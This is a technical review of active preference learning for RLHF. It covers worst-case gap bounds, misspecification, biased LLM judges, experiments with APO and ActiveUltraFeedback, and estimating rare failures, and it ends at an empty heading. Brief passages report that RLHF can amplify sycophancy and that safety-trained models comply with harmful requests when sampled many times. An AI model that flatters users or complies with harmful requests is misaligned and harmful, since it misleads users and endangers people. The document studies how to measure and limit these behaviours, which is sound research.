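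In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) calculated how much larger the suboptimality gap can be than the fitting error. They considered a single decision problem in which the learner observes rewards without noise and some linear function of d features matches every reward to within ε. A learner that measures a near-optimal design of about 4d log log d + 16 actions and fits a linear function by least squares can guarantee a gap of at most about 2ε(1 + √(2d)). With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 630 measurements and a gap of 0.30, thirty times the fitting error. The √d factor arises because small errors on the measured actions can all push the estimate for an unmeasured action in the same direction.

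A learner needs many measurements to avoid this amplification. In a space with many dimensions, an enormous number of feature vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. A linear function that points along the good action's features is correct for that action and nearly zero for the others, so the fitting error is small. But the learner finds out almost nothing about the other actions by measuring one, so it has to try about half of them on average before it finds the good one. For 768 features, Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound implies that guaranteeing a gap below 2ε can take about 13 billion measurements. Duels would not help much, since each one tests only two actions.

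The amplification comes from judging the learner by its worst case. Lattimore and colleagues note that if prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the average squared prediction error approaches the order of ε², with no factor of d. A reward model can therefore predict well on average and still have a large error on the comparison that determines the worst-case gap.

Results on cumulative regret have the same form. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, achieved the optimal regret of order d√T + ε√d · T for linear rewards without knowing ε in advance. Divided by T, the first term shrinks like d/√T, but the second stays at ε√d. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) likewise adds a misspecification term to a regret bound that holds for each context. Nobody has proved such a result for APO. If its bound gained a term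 of ε√d, a fitting error of 0.01 with 100 features would add 0.1, and more labels would not reduce it. After 9.5 million labels, this term would be larger than the shrinking one.

Whether a given ε is small enough depends on how close the best response is to the next best. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) puts the threshold at roughly the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, divided by √d, where d is the number of features. If the fitting error is above this threshold, no algorithm can learn efficiently on some problems. For a smallest gap of 0.1 and 100 features, the threshold is about 0.01.

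Misspecification also changes the role of active sampling. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter. Near its starting point, the policy can only represent rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all labels compare the first response with the third, the fit correctly puts the first one unit above the third, so α = 1, but this also sets the second response's reward to −1, although that response is the best. The policy then picks the first response, with a gap of 1, and even infinitely many clean labels in the same proportions would not change this.

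APO's rule would happen to do well here. It would always compare the first two responses, because they are the furthest apart in feature space, and would find that the second is better. With a well-specified model, the choice of comparisons affects how fast the estimate converges, but with a misspecified one it also affects which policy the learner ends up with.

The BTL model itself may also be wrong, and then a more flexible reward function doesn't help. Under BTL, the log-odds of a beating b, b beating c and c beating a must add up to zero. In the earlier table, where a narrowly beats both rivals and b beats c 99% of the time, they add up to 4.6. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, average the square of this sum over random triples of responses. They prove that if preference probabilities and scores stay away from their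 extremes, DPO's excess loss can't fall below a lower bound set by this average, however large the network is. Their finite-sample bound has separate terms for the limits of the network, the error in BTL and the limited number of labels, and more labels reduce only the last.

Wills and colleagues bound an average logistic loss from below, so the size of their bound does not translate into a worst-case gap. But the fitted reward can get the direction of a preference wrong, as well as its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups, where the labellers' log-odds lean towards one group but the best BTL fit gives the other a higher average reward.

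### Prompts and responses outside the theorem

APO's guarantee covers the prompts in its pool. With a linear reward, a developer can check how far it extends to a new prompt by computing the variance factor, zᵀV⁻¹z, for the comparison between that prompt's answers. In the two-feature example, the optimal design gives every comparison in the pool a factor of 2. A new prompt whose answers differ only in accuracy, by one unit, would have a factor of 3.3, so its standard error would be about 29% larger. But if the two answers also differ in politeness, and no pair in the pool did, the labels contain no information about how much politeness matters. The factor is then infinite, and the guarantee provides no bound for the new prompt.

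The theorem also assumes that the policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward from a known list. In their experiments on language models, Das and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If trained to the optimum, such a policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If it starts with equal probabilities and is trained with τ = 1 on the true rewards in the running example, which are 2.0, 1.9 and 0, it still answers "Jacob Zuma" about 7% of the time. Unlimited labels would not remove this error, because the rewards are already correct. A smaller τ would reduce it, but would also make the policy more sensitive to mistakes in the reward model.

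### Labels that depend on each other

The bound holds only if every new label follows the BTL model with the same reward, regardless of the earlier labels. Shared habits among labellers violate this condition. As calculated earlier, about 1,600 independent verdicts are enough to distinguish a win rate of 52.5% from a coin toss. If any two verdicts have a correlation of just 0.01, those 1,600 carry only as much information as 94 independent ones, and no number of verdicts can carry more than 100 would. Asking the same language model the same question a thousand times can be an extreme case of such correlation.

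Preferences also have to stay the same over time. Jacob Zuma resigned in February 2018, so labels from 2017 and 2019 would favor different answers to the president question. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the two names would look about equally good, and more data with the same mix would strengthen that impression.

Pooling labellers who disagree can also produce a small gap for a policy that serves many people badly. Suppose half of the labellers rate one answer 4 units above another, and the other half rate it 3 units below. Overall it wins 51.5% of its duels, so a policy that picks the other answer has a gap of only 0.06. Yet half of the labellers would reject that policy's choice 98% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels cannot identify such groups and that rankings of at least three responses are needed.

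### Biased labels

The worst-case gap measures a policy against the reward that explains the labels, which may not be the reward the developer cares about. Suppose all the labellers missed the news of Zuma's resignation and rate "Jacob Zuma" at 2.0 and the careful Ramaphosa answer at 0. A policy that answers "Jacob Zuma" then has a gap of zero under their rewards, but a gap of 2.0 under the rewards of informed labellers. More labels from the same people only make the mistake more certain.

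More generally, if the labellers' reward differs from the intended one by at most β on any response, a policy with a gap of g on the labellers' scale can have a gap of up to g + 2β on the intended scale. This is because the labellers may overrate the policy's response by β and underrate the best one by β. More labels reduce g but leave β unchanged. Real datasets contain such biases; *Olmo 3*, for example, reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference data.

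This matters for the label counts because a dataset of tens of millions of pairs depends on language models as judges. The easiest way for a developer to get enough labels to make g small is to use these judges, whose β is unknown.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose comparisons in this situation. It assumes that human preferences follow the BTL model with a linear reward. For a comparison with feature difference z, the human log-odds are z·θ and the judge's are z·θ + w·a, where w describes the features that might sway the judge and a is how much they sway it. The learner has many labels from the judge and fewer from trusted humans.

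Active selection can upset a balance between a judge's errors. Suppose the reward has one feature with a true weight of −0.05. When the feature difference z is 1, the judge's probability of favouring the first response is 0.1 too low, and when z is 2, it is 0.05 too high. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the errors cancel and the fitted weight is exactly −0.05. But APO would query only the comparisons with z = 2, where the judge favours the first response 52.5% of the time instead of 47.5%. The fitted weight is then +0.05, and the policy picks the wrong response on every prompt. On a balanced sample, comparing the judge's labels directly with human ones would have exposed the errors, but comparing the fitted rewards would not.

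Du and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, and to choose comparisons that separate the two. Their method, NAOD, measures the useful information in a design by

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A is the information about the human reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. In the extreme case, the features that bias the judge are the same ones that determine the human reward, and the bias can take any value. With the judge's labels, we can then estimate only the sum θ + a. No number of these labels would improve the estimate of the human reward, so all the useful information would have to come from the humans.

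The main theorem gives a lower limit on the loss from deploying a policy based on an imperfect estimate. For human rewards and judge biases close to given values, no estimator can guarantee a loss below Φ/n to leading order, where n is the number of judge labels and Φ is the quantity that NAOD minimises. Du and colleagues construct an estimator that reaches this limit if human labels make up a fixed share of the data. The loss is an average over prompts, so the theorem does not bound the worst-case gap.

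The theorem assumes that the description w is known. If the learner has to estimate w from m earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and the judge, the expected loss becomes Φ/n + C′/m, plus smaller terms, where C′ depends on the design. More judge labels reduce only the first term. NAOD can then do worse than a simpler rule that ignores the overlap. In a simulation with 960 labels of each kind, NAOD's loss was higher than the simpler rule's when m was small, equal at around m = 960, and lower from twice that number.

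They also tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, with 17 language models as judges. The learner could use 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Averaged over 15 budgets and 15 random splits of the data, NAOD's policy loss was 29.1% lower than the simpler rule's and 18.9% lower than a D-optimal design's. It beat the simpler rule in 14 of the 15 splits.

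These percentages greatly overstate the practical benefit. NAOD's reward model predicted 58.27% of held-out human choices, against 58.21% for the simpler rule and 58.22% for random selection. The loss was also only a proxy, because the reference reward came from a model fitted to other human votes. The budgets excluded 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both humans and judges, which the method used to learn what sways each judge. The experiment shows that the choice of comparisons can limit the damage from bias, but the method still needed thousands of human labels.

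### The limit and the trained system

When a bound tends to zero as policies are trained on more labels, there is, for any positive ε, a number of labels beyond which the bound is below ε. But a trained system has used only one particular number of labels, and at that number the bound may exceed the largest gap any policy could have.

If a bound holds with probability 95% and the developer repeated the whole process of collecting labels and fitting the reward many times, at least 95% of the resulting policies would meet the bound on every prompt in the pool. This probability is easy to misread as the share of prompts on which a single policy meets the bound. The other 5% accounts for random variation in the labels. It doesn't include the chance that the reward isn't linear or that the labellers share a bias, which can't be estimated from the theorem.

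A policy with a gap of zero can still be unsafe, because the gap only compares the policy's response with the other responses on the list. If a user asks how to make a poison, every response on the list explains how, and labellers like them all equally, then any choice has a gap of zero.

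## Tests on language models

The theorems guarantee little with the number of labels developers have, so the practical case for these algorithms depends on experiments. Das et al. and Mehta et al. trained language models on actively selected comparisons, and on most tasks these models did better than models trained on randomly selected ones. A larger study from 2026 gave much poorer results for selection rules from the bandit literature. All three groups measured average performance, but the theorems bound the largest gap on any prompt.

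### APO on film reviews and dialogue

The first experiment by Das and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. The model had to continue a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experiment needed no human labels. The batch version of APO chose from 5,000 pairs of continuations, picking those with the most uncertain reward difference. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen this way (5%) ranked held-out pairs more accurately than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40%).

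They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning against two reward models, one trained on 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, and the other on 40%, chosen at random. APO's policy won 60% of the comparisons between the two policies. APO also had a higher win rate against the starting model than AE-DPO, a variant of AE-Borda for stored datasets.

The second experiment used gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Here a reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the true reward. Das and colleagues sorted about 17,300 pairs by reward difference and deliberately drew an uneven training set of 8,000:

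| Reward difference within the pair | Share of the original pairs | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 43% | 56% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 38% | 31% |
| More than 3 | 19% | 12.5% |

Most pairs that random selection draws from this set are close to ties. After 2,000 labels each, APO's policy again beat the policy trained on randomly selected pairs by 60 to 40 on 2,000 test prompts. Das and colleagues made this set hard for random selection, and they report no comparison on the original mix.

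APO may have won for a reason other than the one in its theorem. The batch version assigns high uncertainty to pairs with a long feature difference, which are often pairs of very different responses. It may therefore have skipped many near-ties and trained on clearer examples. APO also had less freedom than the theorem assumes, because each prompt came with one fixed pair of responses and APO could choose only which pairs to use.

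### AE-Borda-DPO and the Jeopardy! test

At each training step, AE-Borda-DPO considers 96 prompts and keeps the 32 with the largest difference between their optimistic and pessimistic values. It estimates these values by dropout, running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its probabilities vary. For each chosen prompt, GPT-4o-mini compares an answer from the current model with one from the fine-tuned starting model, and DPO updates the current model using the verdicts.

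Mehta and colleagues tested this on four datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, Reddit posts with comments, requests for haikus, and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They trained GPT-2 on all four, and Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on two each. On the first three datasets, they measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, and showed it each pair in both orders. AE-Borda-DPO did better than random selection, mainly late in training. Mehta and colleagues call the results "somewhat noisy with high standard error" because they lacked the resources to run many repetitions.

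The *Jeopardy!* test comes closer to the kind of error that a worst-case measure should penalise. It contains 217,000 questions, each with the correct answer and a plausible wrong one written by GPT-3.5. A correct answer is preferred to an empty one, and an empty one to a wrong one. Training on some trivia questions can't teach a model the answers to others, but it might teach the model when to abstain. Mehta and colleagues therefore made each model answer even where it would have abstained, to check whether the abstention was justified.

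AE-Borda-DPO abstained more often than random selection on questions it would have got wrong. Neither abstained much on questions it would have got right. But both abstained rarely overall, so even AE-Borda-DPO still gave most of its wrong answers. One difficulty is that the training answers came from the models themselves, and Mehta and colleagues had no direct way to include the empty answer among them.

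In a separate test on stored pairs, AE-DPO was the only one of four methods that learned to abstain more often when it would have been wrong, and the effect was modest. Standard DPO quickly learned never to abstain. AE-DPO uses reward estimates instead of Borda scores, so AE-Borda's theorem does not cover it. Its dropout estimates seem somewhat informative, since on 20,560 test questions the model's probabilities varied most for wrong answers.

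### Dueling-bandit rules against simple heuristics

The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026. In March 2026, Melikidze and colleagues released ActiveUltraFeedback, a system for building preference datasets, and used it to compare selection rules on a larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the system collects one response from each of 30 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule then picks two of these responses. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

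Some rules need predicted rewards and uncertainties, which come from 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model. The system retrains these networks after every 64 prompts. Once a dataset is complete, Melikidze and colleagues use it to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

The DPO model was tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests, with answers judged by a language model (AlpacaEval 2). The reward model was tested on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over the model before training, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The last column shows how far apart the judge scored the two responses in a pair, on a scale of 1 to 5.

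| Rule | Pair it selects | Mean gain, four benchmarks | Gain, RewardBench 2 | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.51 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 | 0.18 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are each plausibly the best | 0.023 | 0.224 | 0.27 |
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 | 0.96 |
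| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 | 3.32 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest difference that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | One plausible best and one plausible worst | 0.127 | 0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the answers of one small and one large Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 | 1.63 |

Three rules from research on dueling bandits, InfoMax, MaxMinLCB and double Thompson sampling, did worse than random selection on the four benchmarks by more than 0.008, the margin Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The best rules all paired a good response with a much weaker one. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed, did this with only two scored responses per prompt, while MaxMin needed scores for all 30. DeltaQwen had the highest mean but produced by far the worst reward model.

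AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the spread, with DeltaQwen gaining 0.316 on it and random selection 0.077. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS had the highest average gain, 0.083, compared with 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.036 for random selection and 0.016 for InfoMax.

InfoMax is the closest of these rules to APO, because it always selects the most uncertain pair. Its reward model was better than the one from random selection by less than the significance margin of 0.02, and its benchmark gain was only about a third as large as random selection's. InfoMax often chose answers from small, older models, whose erratic quality was hard to predict. Even the winners in its pairs scored only 3.67 on average, against 4.52 for random selection. With double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, the winners scored about 4.86, but the losers were nearly as good, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. DRTS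 likewise did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues restricted it to the 15 largest models.

Five repetitions confirmed the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB on the four benchmarks, with mean gains of 0.114 and 0.101. On RewardBench 2, the two methods averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single run with random selection. Melikidze and colleagues tuned separate settings for reward models and for DPO, and the repetitions may not have used the best settings for reward models. The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB on RewardBench 2 is uncertain until someone repeats the random run too.

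These results count against uncertainty as a general guide to useful training pairs, but they don't contradict APO's theorem. Every rule received every prompt once, so the comparison tested only the choice of responses. APO's guarantee extends to the whole pool because APO also chooses the prompts, and Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. The labels also broke the BTL assumption, because the response with the higher score always won, even if the difference was tiny and caused by the judge's error.

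### Averages and the largest gap

None of the three papers reports the largest gap over prompts for a language model. Das and colleagues give reward model accuracy, policy win rates and the distribution of rewards. The distribution shows how many responses had a low reward, but a low reward doesn't imply a large gap, since even the best response to a difficult prompt may have a low reward. Mehta and colleagues plot the maximum regret only for their synthetic functions, and give win rates and abstention rates for language models. Melikidze and colleagues report benchmark averages.

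A win rate counts losses but doesn't measure their size, so policies with the same win rate can have very different worst cases. In the experiment with gemma-2b, APO's policy lost on about 800 of the 2,000 test prompts. Its win rate would be the same whether it lost all 800 by a margin of 0.1 or lost 799 by that margin and one by 9. Large margins are possible, since 3,300 of the original pairs differed by more than 3. The experiment therefore supports the claim that APO saves labels, but it doesn't test whether APO keeps the worst-case gap small.

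Das and colleagues could have roughly measured the worst-case gap on the film reviews without human labels, because the classifier there is the true reward by definition. For each test prompt, they could have generated 16 further continuations, scored them all with the classifier, and subtracted the reward of the policy's own continuation from the highest score. The largest difference over the test prompts would be a lower bound on the worst-case gap, since a better continuation or a worse prompt might exist.

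### Why the maximum is hard to measure

Outside such artificial tasks, nobody knows the true reward, and a maximum is very sensitive to errors in the estimates used instead. Suppose a policy's response and 16 alternatives are all equally good on every prompt, so the true gap is zero everywhere. A judge scores each response with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 16 alternatives' scores will exceed the policy's score by about 0.9 on average. Over 2,000 prompts, the largest such difference will be nearly 3. A larger test would increase this false gap because it would include more extreme errors.

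Real judges make many errors. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data and scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored 83.9%, but in early experiments its labels produced much worse fine-tuned models, so a better benchmark score does not guarantee a better judge. Having people recheck the few prompts with the largest apparent gaps would remove most false alarms, but it would not reveal the prompts on which the judge overrated a bad response.

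An automatic judge can check every prompt in a finite pool, but developers cannot know in advance which prompts users will send. Suppose a developer tests n random prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For 2,000 prompts, this limit is 0.15%. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still fail on 1,500 of them. The limit also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. If a test counts any gap above 0.5 as a failure and finds none, any rare failures it missed could have gaps of 0.6 or 9.

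Sampling is another source of rare failures in deployed models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

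Judge errors may explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never complied. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge used in the tests makes this error less often, at least on that model's answers.

### Estimating rare failures from samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer without sampling thousands of times. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count each occurrence as one thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally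 need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to its paraphrases.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. Their method periodically shifts its budget towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, which it identifies from the model's internal representations.

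*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each prompt in a set, the probability that the model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. It then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts. This maximum has the same form as the worst-case gap, with the probability of a bad answer in place of the shortfall in reward.

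The forecast uses a regularity in the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

−log(−log Q(n)) = a · log n + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and extend the line. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold, so the formula predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 1.7%. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failure.

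The tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

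In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so it can change considerably with the test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send prompts like those in the test.

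A developer could try the same approach on reward gaps by measuring them on 1,000 prompts and extrapolating from the ten largest. But judge errors might account for most of those ten. The method also needs moderately bad prompts to predict the worst. The earlier pool with one odd prompt in 10,000 has none, so a sample without that prompt would give a forecast of zero.

The alternative is to search for bad prompts deliberately. If a search finds a prompt with a gap of 3, the worst-case gap over any set that includes this prompt is at least 3. Finding nothing doesn't provide an upper bound, because the search may have missed bad prompts. Jones and colleagues object that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice. This objection matters for predicting harm after deployment, but not for measuring the worst-case gap, which doesn't depend on how often a prompt occurs.

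## Two rival goals: average performance and correct ranking of every pair

The papers that tested these algorithms on language models all reported average performance. Brunskill and colleagues would also make the average the goal, and they choose prompts to suit it. Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also object to the worst-case gap, but because they want the learner to rank every pair of responses correctly, including pairs that no sensible policy would choose between.

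### Choosing prompts for the average

In Brunskill and colleagues' setting, the learner chooses both contexts and actions during training, as AE-Borda and APO do. After training, contexts are drawn from a distribution p that the learner knows, and only the average gap under p counts. The learner sees a noisy numerical reward for one action at a time rather than a comparison of two actions, and the reward is linear in d features.

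They start from a standard bound. If the learner fits the reward by regularised least squares and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, the average gap is at most √(βΓ), with high probability. Here β is a confidence factor of order d or less, and

Γ = average over x from p of [ max over a of φ(x, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, a) ],

where φ(x, a) is the feature vector of an action and Σ is the information matrix of the T observations. Γ takes the variance of the most uncertain action in each context and averages it over the traffic. A G-optimal design would minimise the largest of these variances instead.

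If contexts arrive at random, the expected value of Γ is at least d/T, however the learner picks its actions. This follows from the earlier optimal design result that the variance factors, weighted by each comparison's share of the labels, always average d. Under random sampling, each context's share of the labels matches its share of the traffic, so the average over the traffic can't fall below d.

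A learner that picks its own contexts can break this link. The algorithm computes what share of samples each context and action should get to minimise the average variance factor, then samples accordingly. This minimisation is a convex problem that standard software can solve. If C is the minimum, the average gap is of order √(βC/T) once T exceeds roughly d². C can be as small as a constant and is at most d, because the G-optimal design already achieves d in every context. The bound therefore improves by a factor of up to √d, and the learner needs up to d times fewer observations to reach the same bound.

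The construction with 50 contexts, one of which makes up 98% of the traffic, is an example of such a gain. Each context depends on its own feature, and its best share is proportional to the square root of its probability.

| | Random sampling | Even shares (G-optimal) | Design for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the common context | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Labels on each rare context | 0.04% | 2% | 1% |
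| Variance factor, common context | 1.02 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Variance factor, rare contexts | 2,500 | 50 | 99 |
| Average variance factor over the traffic | 50 | 50 | 3.9 |

Under the design for the average, standard errors for the rare contexts are only 40% larger than under the G-optimal design, whereas random sampling makes them seven times as large. The same square-root rule would give the one odd prompt in 10,000 about 1% of the labels. With 500 labels, a learner following the rule would miss that prompt 0.7% of the time, compared with 95% for random sampling. In both examples, most of the harm to rare prompts comes from drawing prompts at random, and a learner that chooses its prompts avoids most of that harm even if it optimizes only the average. But for a prompt that one user in a million sends, the rule assigns only 0.1% of the labels, and a learner with 500 labels would miss it 61% of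 the time.

A developer can also pursue both goals at once. The proof by Brunskill and colleagues requires every context and action to receive at least half of its share under a near-G-optimal design. If that design is exactly G-optimal, no variance factor exceeds 2d, so the largest standard error is at most 41% above the best possible. The average worsens by no more than a similar constant factor.

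Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) replace numerical rewards with comparisons in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. Each context is a prompt, each arm is a language model, and the policy chooses which model answers. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner chooses only which two models to compare. It samples pairs in proportion to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability that one model beats the other. A pair with an estimated 50% win rate therefore gets almost three times as many labels as a pair at 90%, even if both models in the first pair are poor. Roy and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks like 1/√T and that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate. Their result allows flexible reward models, including neural networks, as long as the errors in the estimated win probabilities shrink faster than T^(−1/4).

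### Warfarin doses and jokes

Brunskill and colleagues tested their active algorithm on records of about 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin. A policy had to choose a low, medium or high dose from 31 features of each patient. The reward was 1 for the correct dose and 0 otherwise, so the average gap is the share of patients who get the wrong dose. The best policy that gives every patient the same dose is wrong for 38.2% of them. The data pool had 17,223 combinations of patient and dose. The active algorithm often reached a similar error rate with 5,000 fewer observations than three methods that choose patients at random.

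The second test used the Jester dataset, in which people rate jokes. The task was to pick the best of five jokes for each of 2,000 users, based on their ratings of 95 other jokes. The method sometimes saved 1,500 of the 10,000 possible observations. Rewards in both datasets are probably not linear, so the method seems to work despite some misspecification.

The warfarin test is a good argument for measuring average performance. Every patient has one correct dose with a reward of 1, so the worst-case gap is 0 if the policy misdoses nobody and 1 whether it misdoses one patient or two thousand. But the tests don't show how the method treats rare contexts, because every patient and every user had the same weight. The savings came from choosing the more informative patients and users.

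### When the traffic is unknown or changes

The average criterion requires a distribution over contexts, which a developer may only be able to estimate. Brunskill and colleagues prove that their guarantee weakens gradually as the estimate gets worse. If the estimate misplaces a share v of the traffic, C grows by an amount of order d·v. In the construction with 50 contexts, misplacing 10% would add about 5 to a C of 3.9, ignoring constants. A developer can estimate the distribution from past prompts without any labels, and about 680,000 prompts would be enough to preserve the √d improvement in that construction with 95% confidence. In the warfarin and joke tests, a distribution estimated from one random draw for every four contexts worked almost as well as the true one.

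Past prompts are less informative if future users behave differently. But when a share v of the traffic moves to other prompts, the average gap can rise by at most v times the worst-case gap.

Rare prompts can also matter more than common ones. A question about an overdose may be one prompt in 100,000, yet a bad answer to it could do more harm than a thousand bad answers to requests for haikus. If the developer can list such prompts in advance, the average criterion can account for them, because Char and colleagues already weight each context by both importance and frequency. Taking the maximum guards against bad answers to prompts whose importance nobody has recognised, provided they are in the pool.

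### Between the average and the maximum

A small average gap limits how much of the traffic can have a large gap. By Markov's inequality, if the average gap is m, the gap exceeds ε on at most a fraction m/ε of the traffic, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above m. For example, if the average gap is 0.01, the gap exceeds 0.5 on at most 2% of the traffic.

If a service answers a million prompts a day with an average gap of 0.01, those answers can still include 20,000 with a gap of 0.5. To rule out a gap above 0.5 on any of 10,000 equally likely prompts, the average alone would have to be at most 0.00005. If the average shrinks at a 1/√T rate, where T is the number of labels, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.00005 takes 40,000 times as many labels. Lowering the average is therefore an inefficient way to guarantee a small gap on every prompt.

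A tail average is a compromise between the two goals. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025) choose policies by the average outcome among the worst-off share α of the population in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst outcome. The same measure applied to gaps would average them over the share α of traffic where the policy does worst. For Policy A from the earlier example, which fails badly on one prompt in a hundred, the tail average is 0.03 at α = 100%, 0.21 at 10% and 2.0 at 1%. Policy B has a gap of 0.1 everywhere, so its tail average is always 0.1 and it is the better policy for any α below about 22%.

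The tail average at α = 10% is also the highest average gap that could result from a change in traffic if no prompt became more than ten times as common. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) bounds the error of policies trained for the worst distribution near the observed one. The bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for n observations, and faster if the better choice is clear in most contexts.

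Fan and colleagues applied their criterion to a trial of job training in the United States. Policies aimed at the whole population, or at the bottom 80%, could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%. However, the tail in their criterion consists of people with bad outcomes, some of whom might do badly under any policy. A tail defined by suboptimality gaps would include only cases where a better choice was available.

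The effect of averaging over only the worst cases also depends on what counts as a case. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), risk-averse RLHF averages over the worst share of the responses a model might give to each prompt. This discourages occasional bad answers, but a prompt on which the model always does badly can still have little effect on the average over prompts.

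Another compromise is to average within each group and take the maximum over groups. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of DPO that gives more weight to the demographic groups with the highest loss. It reports that this narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34%, with no change in the average win rate. A maximum over groups is easier for a developer to measure than a maximum over prompts, because each group supplies many test cases.

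The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) warns that gains in worst-group accuracy from better prompts depend on which group happens to be the worst and on how many groups there are. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in every group and each group has 100 test prompts, chance alone will raise the observed failure rate to about 15% in the worst of ten groups and about 17% in the worst of fifty. A large group's average can also hide a single prompt on which the model does terribly, just as the overall average can.

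### Ranking every pair

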